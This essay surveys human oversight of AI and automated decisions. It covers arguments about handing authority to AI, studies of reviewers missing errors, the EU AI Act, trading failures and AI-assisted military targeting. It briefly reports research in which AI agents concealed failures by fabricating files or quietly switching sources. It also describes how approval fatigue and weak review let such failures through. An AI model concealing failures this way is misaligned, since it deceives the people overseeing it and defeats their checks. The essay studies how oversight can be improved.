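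The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, as Henselmans and colleagues recount, distinguishes between justifying a decision through solitary reasoning, addressed to nobody in particular, and justifying it to the people affected, who can dispute it. He holds that moral justification requires a real discussion with those people. The models that simulated a negotiation in Levine and colleagues' experiment did something in between, because they tried to predict what the affected people would say but did not ask them.

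Real people may say something that no simulation includes. The Secretary Agent might correctly predict that a student would object to losing her half-hour, but not that she would be happy with ten minutes in the corridor. Even a perfect prediction of her answer would not amount to her agreement, just as my neighbour has not agreed to a contract if someone forges her signature, even if she would have signed it. But real discussions take place at human speed. A practical compromise would be for people to discuss the rules, and for machines to simulate the objections in individual cases where nobody has time to ask. Henselmans and colleagues also note that the two approaches are compatible.

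John Danaher, by contrast, asks whether people should always want to keep the burden of deciding. In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), he argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome. Moral considerations often conflict so that any choice leaves something to regret. People can pretend that the choice was not tragic, make it and live with the psychological consequences, or hand it to someone else. Each response has drawbacks, and handing the choice to another person merely moves the burden. Danaher thinks a machine can take over the burden with less harm to anyone, but only if people accept that nobody will then be responsible in the usual way.

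If a hospital has one ventilator and two patients who will die without it, the doctor who chooses between them may be haunted by it for years, however well she chooses. A coin toss would spare her that, and so would a machine, which could also take account of who was more likely to survive. The dead patient's family would still have someone to ask if the hospital had chosen the machine and its criteria and had to defend both. The hospital would then be answerable for the decision even though nobody could be blamed for it, which seems to give Danaher most of what he wants. But a hospital whose doctors no longer suffer over such choices may be under less pressure to buy a second ventilator.

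### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued publicly about handing authority to AI. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills's sources were unnamed people familiar with internal discussions. Proponents draw an analogy to self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive much less once statistics show that machines drive more safely. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, had often argued for human control, and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

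Rivals had already objected to the general idea without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said, "I want people to have the agency over the future", and elsewhere called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes", and distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He also held that neither efficiency nor security could justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). He accused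 rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Mustafa Suleyman, who leads AI at Microsoft, agreed with him (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*).

He had said in February that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". But he has also said that people will often want "to stay in charge", even where a machine would decide better. The second remark separates good reasoning from authority, much as defenders of a non-delegable core do. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that it is reasonable to infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders.

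Others think the leaders' expectations matter more than their wishes. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told an audience at Harvard that the industry has a "silent consensus" that machines will replace people as the main force in society. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him: "It is consensus because people share the intuition that it is inevitable." He urged his listeners to reject it, and published a version of the lecture, *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), as his own view rather than OpenAI's. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes an employee of a large AI company who fits Ball's description. The man said that rule by an AI was not his "preferred outcome", but that he could see no other once superintelligence arrived.

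Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, agrees that a handover is unwanted but thinks that none of the companies has a workable alternative. The only less bad option he knows of is not to build superintelligent systems. If he is right, Altman's support for human agency and Amodei's support for democracy are poor guides to what would happen once such systems are built. But even if people will lose authority, it does not follow that they ought to give it up.

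The comparison with cars is also weaker than its proponents suggest. Accident statistics can show whether people or machines should drive because nearly everyone in a car wants to arrive alive. Voters disagree about what a government should aim at, so no statistics can show that a machine has chosen the right aim for them.

Amodei's distinction between governing and completing tasks is a sensible answer to this, but it blurs when there are many tasks. The Secretary Agent only completed tasks, but together those tasks determined how the head of the research group divided her time. If a welfare ministry let agents handle every claim from beginning to end, the agents could end up making much of its policy on doubtful cases, even though parliament had never voted to let them govern.

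## Whether people can still review what machines decide

Most proposals for keeping machines accountable rely on someone reviewing their work at some point. A welfare ministry that lets AI agents handle claims, for example, can still require an official to approve each ruling. If reviewers catch most serious mistakes, much of the argument that people are too slow to control what machines decide no longer holds, because a person can review decisions she could never have made at the machine's speed. If reviewers don't catch them, the official's signature may hide the fact that nobody judged the case. Claimants might then be worse off than with no reviewer, because everyone would assume that someone had checked.

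### Why reviewers miss mistakes

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) explains that this bias can lead people to follow bad advice, or to do nothing because the machine raised no alarm. For example, London police checking matches from a live facial recognition system judged them correct three times as often as they were. Green also cites evidence that the bias persists after training and explicit instructions to verify the machine's output.

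Attention can fade even in someone who doesn't particularly trust the machine. A guard who has watched an empty car park for months may miss a burglar on the screen. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that people who supervise a system that rarely needs them become passive and lose track of what it is doing. When something goes wrong, they have to work out what has been happening before they can intervene sensibly.

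Approval fatigue sets in when an agent asks for permission so often that people stop paying attention to what they approve. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and its later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. These figures do not prove that anyone was careless, because if 97% of the requests were harmless, a perfect reviewer would also have approved 97%.

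To find out whether people were checking requests before approving them, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other requests. Fatigue may explain the decline, but it can't explain why more than four in five testers who got the command early approved it.

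The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they had less to lose than someone protecting their own files. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it published the figures to explain why it was replacing most requests with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Even so, the 13.6% figure would need a very large correction before it indicated effective review.

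*Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, is about skill loss. Engineers automate a job because the machine does it better than the operator, and then ask the same operator to supervise the machine. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". The operator gets less practice than before but must take over in the cases the machine cannot handle.

There is some evidence of this in medicine. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study in which doctors found fewer adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in colonoscopies without AI after they had begun using it routinely. Because the study compared results before and after the change, it cannot rule out other causes, and the review concludes that the evidence of harm from relying on AI is limited. Schwarz offered even less evidence for her similar prediction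 about decisions to kill. Mitchell and colleagues also worry that beginners may never acquire the skill.

Even an alert and sceptical expert can judge only what she sees. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Other researchers found that agents sometimes concealed a failure by fabricating a file or using a different source without saying so. Accurate information can also mislead by drawing attention to some factors over others. In experiments that Green describes, judges, law students and laypeople who saw risk scores gave more weight to risk in simulated court decisions, apparently without realising it.

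Each of these problems needs its own remedy. Rest may restore a reviewer's attention but not her skill. A more detailed log helps a reviewer who has too little information, but makes things worse for one who already approves entries without reading them.

### Doctors and a failing AI

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, npj Digital Medicine, November 2026) reports a randomised experiment on whether physicians would notice an AI aid breaking down. The 48 participants classified 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI's recommendations. The researchers told them that the system had been 96% accurate in validation, but had edited the recommendations so that 90% were right in the first ten recordings, 60% in the next ten, 50% in the ten after that, and none in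 the last ten. They also paired each of the last ten sounds with the image of a different recording, as a further sign of a serious malfunction.

Half of the participants saw the AI's recommendation before they answered. The others had to answer before seeing it, and could then change their answers. Psychologists call making people answer first a cognitive forcing technique. It is supposed to make people think for themselves, so that they notice when the machine is wrong.

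Average accuracy fell from 81% on the first ten recordings to 58% on the last ten. The participants did not follow the AI blindly, or they would have scored zero on the last ten. But tossing a coin would have scored about 50%, because half of the recordings were abnormal.

Judging the recordings before seeing the AI's recommendation did not help. In the last ten recordings, participants who did this averaged 52%, against 65% for those who saw the recommendation first. Their initial answers had not become significantly less accurate during the experiment, so they must often have been right and then changed their minds. They lost confidence in their own judgement sooner than they lost trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led them to doubt themselves instead of the AI. Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants mentioned that the system had become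 less reliable, and only 18 said so when the researchers asked directly whether it had changed.

Whether the participants succeeded as reviewers depends on what they are compared with. Schlicker and colleagues propose that oversight works if people with the AI do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than people without it. At the start, the AI alone would have scored 90%, and the participants did worse than that because they overruled it. Later, they did better than the failing AI but worse than they had done unaided. Patients would have been better off with the AI alone while it worked and with the doctor alone once it had failed, but a hospital that doesn't know whether its AI has failed cannot tell which to use.

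The study has several limitations. Of the 48 "physicians", 18 were final-year medical students, although professional experience made no difference to the results. The participants had no patient in front of them and no other test results, and apparently nobody told them whether their answers were right. The AI always deteriorated in the same order, so the order itself may have affected the results. The study also can't separate the effect of the bad advice on the final drop from the effect of the mismatched images. A real system would be unlikely to go from 90% right to always wrong within 40 cases. Doctors would have more time to notice a slower decline, but the change each day would be smaller.

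### Where review worked

Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did better. When someone reports suspected abuse or neglect, a call worker decides whether to open an investigation. To help with that decision, a tool scores the risk that the authorities will have to remove the child from home within two years. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examines whether workers noticed when the scores they saw were miscalculated.

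Workers corrected the tool's errors to a considerable extent, though not completely. They chose to investigate about 30% of the cases with the lowest displayed scores, and were more likely to investigate when the correct score would have been higher. They were worse at recognising scores that were too high, except among the very highest scores. At that level they needed approval to drop a case, but still investigated only 66% of cases. These comparisons don't show whether workers made the right decision about each family.

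The workers knew what the caller had said and could look up the family's records, so they had information that a wrong score did not reflect. The physicians had little to weigh against the AI's opinion except their own opinion of the same recording.

The workers were also looking for scores that did not fit the facts, whereas Huq's probation officers replaced a tool's forecasts with their own. People seem to be better at spotting errors in the facts a machine uses than at improving on its predictions when those facts are correct.

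Cancer screening, often cited as a success for doctors working with AI, provides good evidence for using the AI but weak evidence that anyone can review its decisions. *Augmentation or erosion* reports that AI assistance increased detection in mammography and colonoscopy. In mammography, it also reduced the reading workload, and the rate of cancers appearing between screenings was no worse. But an accurate aid can improve a doctor's results even if she never catches one of its mistakes. In experiments, radiologists could be misled both by wrong prompts and by missing ones.

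People may also review better when they are shown a plan instead of a single action. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it presented for approval, but only 3% of its requests to carry out a single action. Users might reject a plan because they have changed their minds, so the rejection rate doesn't measure how many mistakes they catch, but they are evidently paying attention. Plans come up less often than commands and cover a whole piece of work, and users are well placed to judge whether a plan is what they want.

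### What Article 14 requires

*Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, watch for anomalies, interpret and override its output, and stop it safely.

Reviewers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. The evidence suggests awareness will not protect them much. Besides the studies Green cites, *Augmentation or erosion* describes a trial in which physicians trained in AI literacy were still misled by wrong advice. Article 14 requires effective oversight but sets no test of whether reviewers catch mistakes.

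The rule is stricter for systems that identify people remotely, for instance by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This should help if the second person checks the match from scratch, though both may defer to the same machine. But the requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate, and a false match in these areas can lead to someone being detained.

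Companies do not have to comply with Article 14 yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duty until 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of how they are used, such as recruitment systems, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Lawmakers attributed the delay to late technical standards and unprepared national authorities. A recruitment system that enters service in November 2027 may never have to comply unless someone significantly changes its design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change.

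Many AI agents will fall outside the rule. *AI Agents Under EU Law* classifies an agent that ranks job candidates as high-risk, but not an ordinary coding agent, so Article 14 would usually not apply when developers click through a coding agent's requests. Gardhouse and colleagues add that the Act's oversight duties suit agents badly because companies build agents to work largely without people. *AI Agents Under EU Law* reports that in early 2026 the European standard on human oversight was still a draft and the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically about agents.

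### Signatures and blame

Green examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Of these, 20 restrict decisions made solely by machines, 14 require that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. Green objects that the policies depend on people being able to oversee algorithms, which most of the research suggests they cannot do reliably.

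Green also argues that requiring human oversight makes bad systems look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use a risk score in sentencing as long as they also used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score is useless if it never changes a sentence, and that if it does, the court still has to decide whether it is accurate and fair enough to do so. He thinks officials should improve an algorithm or stop using it if they trust it only because they expect people to overrule it often.

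A reviewer may take the blame for a system she did not choose. Police in Detroit arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The companies that produced the system blamed the people using it. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detective and the commanding officer were disciplined.

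At that error rate, even excellent reviewers would not have made the system safe. Suppose it produces 100 matches, 96 of them wrong, and officers reject nine in ten of the wrong matches and none of the right ones. They will accept about ten wrong matches and four right ones, so roughly 70% of the matches they confirm will be wrong. The detective could have investigated more carefully, and it is fair to ask him why he didn't. But the chief made mistakes like this almost inevitable when he adopted the system, and he is responsible for that earlier choice on the drunk driver's principle.

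Effective review also depends on how employers treat reviewers. If a manager judges an official by how many cases she closes each hour, every doubt she raises counts against her. If she approves a bad decision under that pressure, she may owe the claimant an explanation, but much of the blame belongs to whoever set the target.

Green's evidence does not show that review always fails. He is concerned with people who judge an algorithm's output as it appears, not those who set its limits beforehand, and he acknowledges that the Allegheny staff corrected many errors. His proposal, which he calls institutional oversight, allows for such cases. Before using an algorithm for important decisions, an agency would have to justify it in writing, with evidence that any human oversight works, and win public approval. This would put the burden of proof on the agency instead of the official who signs the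 decisions, but an agency that wanted the system badly enough might produce evidence as empty as the veterans' board's quality checks.

### Fewer and better-informed reviews

Mitchell and colleagues agree that human oversight of AI agents is failing, but think developers and employers could do much to improve it. They would start by asking people to review less often. Suppose an agent asks a developer to approve 200 commands a day, and she spends ten seconds on each, or about 33 minutes in total. In that time she could review four finished pieces of work for eight minutes each and see how the agent's actions fit together.

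When people review a decision afterward, the agent has already acted, so irreversible actions still need escalation triggers. Software can check exact rules, such as spending limits.

Mitchell and colleagues also recommend that reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's. Green considered this promising because it had improved results in some earlier experiments, but it did not help Schlicker's physicians. It probably works only for people confident enough to stand by their first answer. A hospital might help physicians more by showing them how often the AI has been wrong recently than by repeating its high pre-deployment score.

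Employers can plant mistakes in an agent's work to find out whether reviewers are paying attention. Approval rates cannot show this, because careful and careless reviewers may approve the same proportion of requests. A reviewer who normally catches half of all mistakes would miss ten in a row only about one time in a thousand. If she misses ten, her employer has good reason to give her a rest, more training or different work. But if the planted mistakes are obvious, the test doesn't show whether she would catch subtle ones. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that employers may use such monitoring to judge staff rather than to support them.

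Other proposals would change the job itself. People could do some of the work without AI to keep up their skills, and take turns at reviewing so nobody does it for too long. Mitchell and colleagues would bar people from reviewing work if they benefit from its approval, and would stop employers from rewarding staff for how much work they get through. These measures cost money and use up some of the time the machine was supposed to save. They may also be unpopular, since some evidence suggests that people dislike systems that make them think harder.

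Some critics reply that people will adapt to AI agents as they adapted to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine only returns results for someone to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that someone has to authorise. People are adapting, but not always by reviewing better. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began with permission checks switched off.

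Poor review might even make later agents harder to review. If developers train agents on people's approvals, a tired reviewer who accepts any fluent plan will reward the agent for fluency, and later versions may produce plans that are easier to skim and harder to question. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a risk but have not observed it. The risk would be a good reason for developers to test approvals against an independent measure, such as planted mistakes, before training on them.

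An institution can also detect failures that no single reviewer could reasonably notice. Schlicker and colleagues point out that hospitals and developers can monitor an AI across many patients. Suppose its accuracy falls from 90% to 60%. A doctor who sees ten of its recommendations would get about four wrong ones instead of one, but wouldn't know which were wrong. A hospital that compared 50 recommendations with confirmed diagnoses would find only about 30 correct instead of about 45. That would be strong evidence of a fault, even if every doctor had missed it.

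But confirmed diagnoses may take weeks, and about 20 of those 50 patients would already have received a wrong recommendation. Until the hospital notices the problem, patients depend on their doctors. A doctor is most likely to help if she has information the machine lacks, as the call workers in Allegheny County did. If the AI classifies a patient's heart sounds as normal but his lips are blue, she has a good reason to overrule it.

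## Whether speed can be limited in financial markets and war

Reviewers often do badly because someone has given them too little time. Asking for longer reviews may be pointless if competition forces machines to be fast, but if people chose the speed, they can be held responsible for that choice and may be able to reverse it. Financial firms and armed forces both faced this problem early.

Competition can make everyone faster without making anyone better off. Suppose two trading firms compete for $15 million a year in profits that go to whichever is faster, and faster equipment costs $5 million a year. If neither buys it, they split the profits and make $7.5 million each. If only one buys it, that firm makes $10 million and its rival makes nothing. Each firm therefore does better by buying, whether or not the other buys. But if both buy, they split the profits again and make only $2.5 million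 each after paying for the equipment. A regulator could leave both better off by forbidding the purchase. Rival armies may be in the same position, but they have no common regulator. If this explanation is right, it should be possible to limit speed in markets but not in war.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

American share prices were already falling on the afternoon of May 6, 2010, when a large investment firm decided to sell 75,000 "E-mini" contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. These contracts are bets on the future level of the S&P 500 share index. The firm used a program that kept its sales at about 9% of recent trading volume, regardless of the price or how quickly the contracts sold. Staff of the two American market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed what followed. Their findings, published that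 September, appear in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010).

The program began selling at 2:32 p.m. Many of the buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second. They soon began trading the contracts among themselves. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. This trading raised the volume, so the selling program sold faster, although hardly anyone wanted to keep what it sold. By 2:45 it had sold about 35,000 contracts for $1.9 billion, and buyers' outstanding orders had fallen to less than 1% of that morning's level.

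At 2:45:28 the Chicago exchange's software stopped trading in E-minis for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to recover. Five seconds is too short for anyone to reconsider a $4 billion sale, and the selling program kept running afterwards. The pause seems to have helped by giving buyers time to place new orders, though we can't tell from one recovery what would have happened without it.

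It did not protect ordinary shares, which trade on many exchanges. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. Some shares sold for a penny. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in many of the falling shares, but traders could send orders to exchanges that had not. The exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades.

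### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a firm that handled about a tenth of American share trading, had a simpler problem two years later. In July 2012 it updated the program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. A technician didn't install the update on one of the program's eight servers, which still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), that code originally counted the shares it bought or sold and stopped when an order was filled. Knight moved the counter in 2005 and never retested the code.

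When the market opened at 9:30 a.m. on 1 August, customers' orders reached the faulty server, which filled them over and over. In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 small orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up holding about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and owing about $3.15 billion of others. Getting rid of these positions cost more than $460 million, or roughly $10 million for each minute the program had run.

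Knight's staff had time to prevent this. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent them 97 emails naming an error in the program, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and staff generally did not read them. Once trading began, senior employees saw a large position building up, but their monitoring screen did not show the limits that applied, and it lagged when trading was heavy. Engineers looked for the fault while the program kept trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which spread the fault to those servers too.

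The engineers had far more time than Klein's fire commanders, but they had no experience of such a failure and no written instructions on when to disconnect. The account where the shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but no software enforced it. If the position had grown evenly, it would have passed that limit in less than a second. Only an automatic check could have stopped it there, and someone could have set one up months earlier.

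### What market rules ask of people

Regulators responded to the flash crash by adding trading pauses and then price bands. They were already working on rules for the checks firms must make before sending orders. None of these rules requires a person to approve each trade.

| Rule | When it operates | What it asks of people |
|---|---|---|
| Trading pause | After a price has moved too far | Reconsider their orders before trading resumes |
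| Price band | Whenever a trade would fall outside a permitted range | Set the range beforehand |
| Limits on orders | Before each order reaches an exchange | Set the limits, review them every year and certify that they comply |
| Firms' liability | After a violation | Explain the failure, pay any penalty and correct the controls |

Soon after the crash, the chair of the SEC announced a trading pause for any share whose price moved too far. The first version stopped trading in a share on every exchange for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes. This closed the gap that the New York exchange had left when it alone slowed trading. But a pause triggered by price moves can miss a broken program. Of the 154 stocks in Knight's case, only 37 moved by more than 10% with Knight's trades making up more than half the volume.

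Price bands began to replace these pauses in 2013. For most large companies, exchanges refuse trades more than 5% above or below the average price of the previous five minutes. If that average is $100, nobody can sell the share for less than $95. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes.

The bands worked badly on 24 August 2015, when share prices fell sharply at the opening. Exchanges paused trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and funds, some of them repeatedly. The pauses were meant to give people time to think, but they also deprived them of information they needed. A fund's value depends on the shares it holds, so traders found it harder to judge what a fund was worth when some of those shares had stopped trading. Regulators and exchanges later changed how trading restarts after a pause.

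A separate rule stops trading across the whole American stock market for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day. It took effect four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. On three of those days the index closed lower than when trading stopped. Investors had good reason to think that companies were worth less, so these further falls don't mean the pauses failed. A pause can give people time to check their orders, but it should not prevent them from selling afterward.

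The rule on order limits came closest to what Baum and colleagues want for AI agents. The SEC adopted it in November 2010, and most brokers had to comply from July 2011. Software must block orders that would take a firm past its financial limits or that look like mistakes, such as duplicates. The firm must regularly review whether these controls work, and its chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule.

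Knight lost its $460 million after that rule had taken effect. Its chief executive had signed a certificate in March 2012 stating only that Knight had "processes" for complying, and he did not notice that this fell short of certifying compliance. After a trading desk lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011 by using test data in a live market, the firm fixed that fault but did not consider whether other programs might send bad orders. The case shows that firms can break such a rule, but it is weak evidence against the limits, since Knight had not put the required ones in place. The mistakes that limits prevent rarely make the news, so the benefits of limits are harder to measure.

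Knight paid a $12 million fine, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). It settled without admitting or denying most of the findings. The SEC did not have to show that anyone meant to make the trades, or find an employee who could have stopped each one. But Knight's liability still depended on fault, because the SEC found that its controls were not reasonably designed. The drunk driver's principle fits this case better than strict moral answerability.

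The fine was less than 3% of what the mistake cost Knight, so the loss probably gave the firm a stronger incentive to prevent another mistake than the fine did. A welfare ministry or an army lacks that incentive because its mistakes mostly hurt other people.

### Twenty seconds for a target

Many military AI systems recommend targets but cannot attack them. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) argue in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* that these decision-support systems can weaken human control almost as much as autonomous weapons do. A person remains formally in the loop because she can accept, change or reject each recommendation, but whether she exercises any judgement depends on what she knows and how much time she has.

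Their main example is Israel's war in Gaza. In 2023 and 2024, +972 Magazine published interviews with anonymous Israeli intelligence sources about systems that compile lists of targets. One source said automation had raised the targeting division's output from 50 targets a year to 100 a day. Another, who described the Lavender system for identifying suspected militants, said he spent about 20 seconds on each person, mostly to make sure the target was male. According to the reports, Lavender's error rate was about 10%.

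At that pace, one officer could approve 1,000 people in less than six hours, about 100 of them wrongly identified. Israel's armed forces have said that analysts must examine each target independently. The accounts rest on anonymous sources, so they are weaker evidence than an official inquiry would be.

The sources also said that their superiors judged them by how many targets they produced, and one compared the work to a factory. Amoroso and colleagues point out that an officer who overrides the machine may take the blame if she is wrong, whereas one who follows it can blame the machine. She also sees the machine's recommendation before anything else, and people tend to stay close to the first answer they see. These pressures add to automation bias.

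More staff could have relieved some of the pressure. If a division produces 100 targets a day and wants to spend an hour checking each, it needs 13 analysts working eight-hour shifts. That is a small number for an army, though finding 13 people who know enough to question the intelligence might be harder. Even when a machine finds targets quickly, commanders determine how long people spend on each one by deciding how many targets to attack and how many people should check them.

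### The war with Iran

The United States used similar technology on a larger scale when it and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Its Maven Smart System, made by Palantir, combines satellite and drone images, radar signals and other intelligence to suggest targets. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026). O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) gives the 13,000 figure for the first month, but the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* attributes the 38-day count to the White House.

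That averages about 340 targets a day. Al-Monitor (2026) reports that the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, estimated a similar pace of 300 to 500 a day after three weeks. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* puts the first day's total at ten times what was possible before Maven.

On the first day, American forces struck a target about every 86 seconds. That interval doesn't measure how long anyone had to judge each target, because many people worked at once and could have prepared targets before the war. Steven Feldstein, a former American official whom O'Connor interviewed, called the time for review "exceedingly small" but gave no figure. RTÉ reported that Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the operation, said people would always make the final decisions, and that AI could reduce work that had taken hours or days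 to seconds.

One of the first day's strikes hit a girls' school in the southern city of Minab. O'Connor reports 156 civilian deaths, including 120 children. The headline of Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* (2026) gives 123 deaths. A United Nations mission counted 157 and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. According to Al-Monitor, the school's building had once belonged to a military complex.

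News reports have blamed the Minab strike on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the site. David Petraeus, a retired American general, said he believed a person had made the final decision. The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, so nobody outside it can say how much haste or AI contributed.

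If the intelligence was out of date, a longer look at the same file might not have saved the school. Someone would have had to compare the file with a recent image or ask whether the building had changed hands. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the American government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. He thinks AI could speed up that kind of mistake. He also complains that armed forces rarely ask developers for features to protect civilians.

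There is little evidence that AI has made American targeting more accurate. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, examined AI's early use in Somalia and found no sign that it had reduced civilian harm, which rose after its introduction. This doesn't prove that AI caused the increase, because American forces might also have changed how often or where they attacked.

### Who sets the clock

Amoroso and colleagues distinguish an inherent shortage of time from an induced one. A nuclear attack creates an inherent shortage, because a missile usually arrives less than 30 minutes after launch regardless of what commanders want. The reviewers in Gaza were short of time largely because commanders expected them to keep up with the machine.

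Some time pressure in war is inherent, because a crew cannot control how fast a possible attacker approaches. In 1988, the crew of the American warship USS *Vincennes*, within range of Iranian aircraft, mistook an airliner for an attacker and shot it down, killing 290 people. The ship did not use AI, and investigators blamed human error.

The United States chose the day it attacked Iran and could have spent weeks checking the buildings on its list, since a school building is not an approaching threat that forces a quick decision. It may have wanted to hit many targets at once, before Iranian forces could move or hide, but wanting a fast attack is no reason to rush the checks beforehand. Some targets, such as a missile launcher on a lorry, do appear and vanish within minutes, and for these the enemy does limit the time for review.

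Speed also protects people when others control how much time they have to respond. The Washington Institute reports that AI cut the time needed to warn American aircrews of threats from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. Slowing those warnings to human pace would put aircrews at risk without improving anyone's decisions. A single speed limit for all military AI would therefore be a bad rule.

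However, faster machines do not always relieve an inherent shortage of time. Some planners hope that AI will detect missile launches sooner and give leaders more time to decide whether to respond. Amoroso and colleagues argue that leaders would have to spend much of that extra time checking the machine. They would need to do this because its accuracy in tests would be weak evidence that a particular alarm was real, it might make mistakes that no person would, and its reasons might be hard to follow.

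Real attacks are so rare that even a very accurate warning system would produce mostly false alarms. Suppose the chance of a real attack on a given day is one in a million, and the chance of a false alarm is one in 10,000. About 99% of alarms would then be false. If AI saved three minutes but checking its report took five, leaders would have less time to decide than before. A state that attacked because of a false alarm might sincerely believe it was defending itself, and lawyers disagree about whether such a mistake could excuse it.

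### Restraint without a regulator

Rival states have limited fast weapons without a common regulator. In 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Some of these could have reached their targets within about ten minutes, which left leaders hardly any time to check whether a warning was genuine. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles while each other's inspectors watched. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew and accused Russia of violating it.

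States have also agreed to restraint without inspections. In 1995, members of a UN convention banned lasers designed to blind soldiers permanently, and the United States, Russia and China all joined the ban. Armies had little to lose, because they had hardly begun to use these lasers and had other ways of disabling soldiers. Members of the same convention failed to start treaty talks on autonomous weapons in November 2026.

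Limits on the speed of targeting lack both advantages. Inspectors can't check how long foreign officers spend thinking as easily as they can count missiles. A government might promise that its officers will consider each target for ten minutes, but an officer could cut that to ten seconds without moving any equipment. Armed forces also believe that speed wins wars. Amoroso and colleagues want a binding treaty on human control of decision-support systems, but they expect little from one soon and propose national military manuals as the second-best option.

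The simple explanation also fits markets imperfectly, because a common regulator is neither sufficient nor always necessary. Having one did not prevent Knight's losses, and the price bands caused confusion in 2015 even though they applied to every exchange. Exchanges can sometimes act on their own. The Chicago exchange could halt all trading in E-minis in 2010 because it all took place there. IEX, a smaller American exchange, delays incoming orders by 350 millionths of a second to protect slower investors, and some investors prefer it for that reason.

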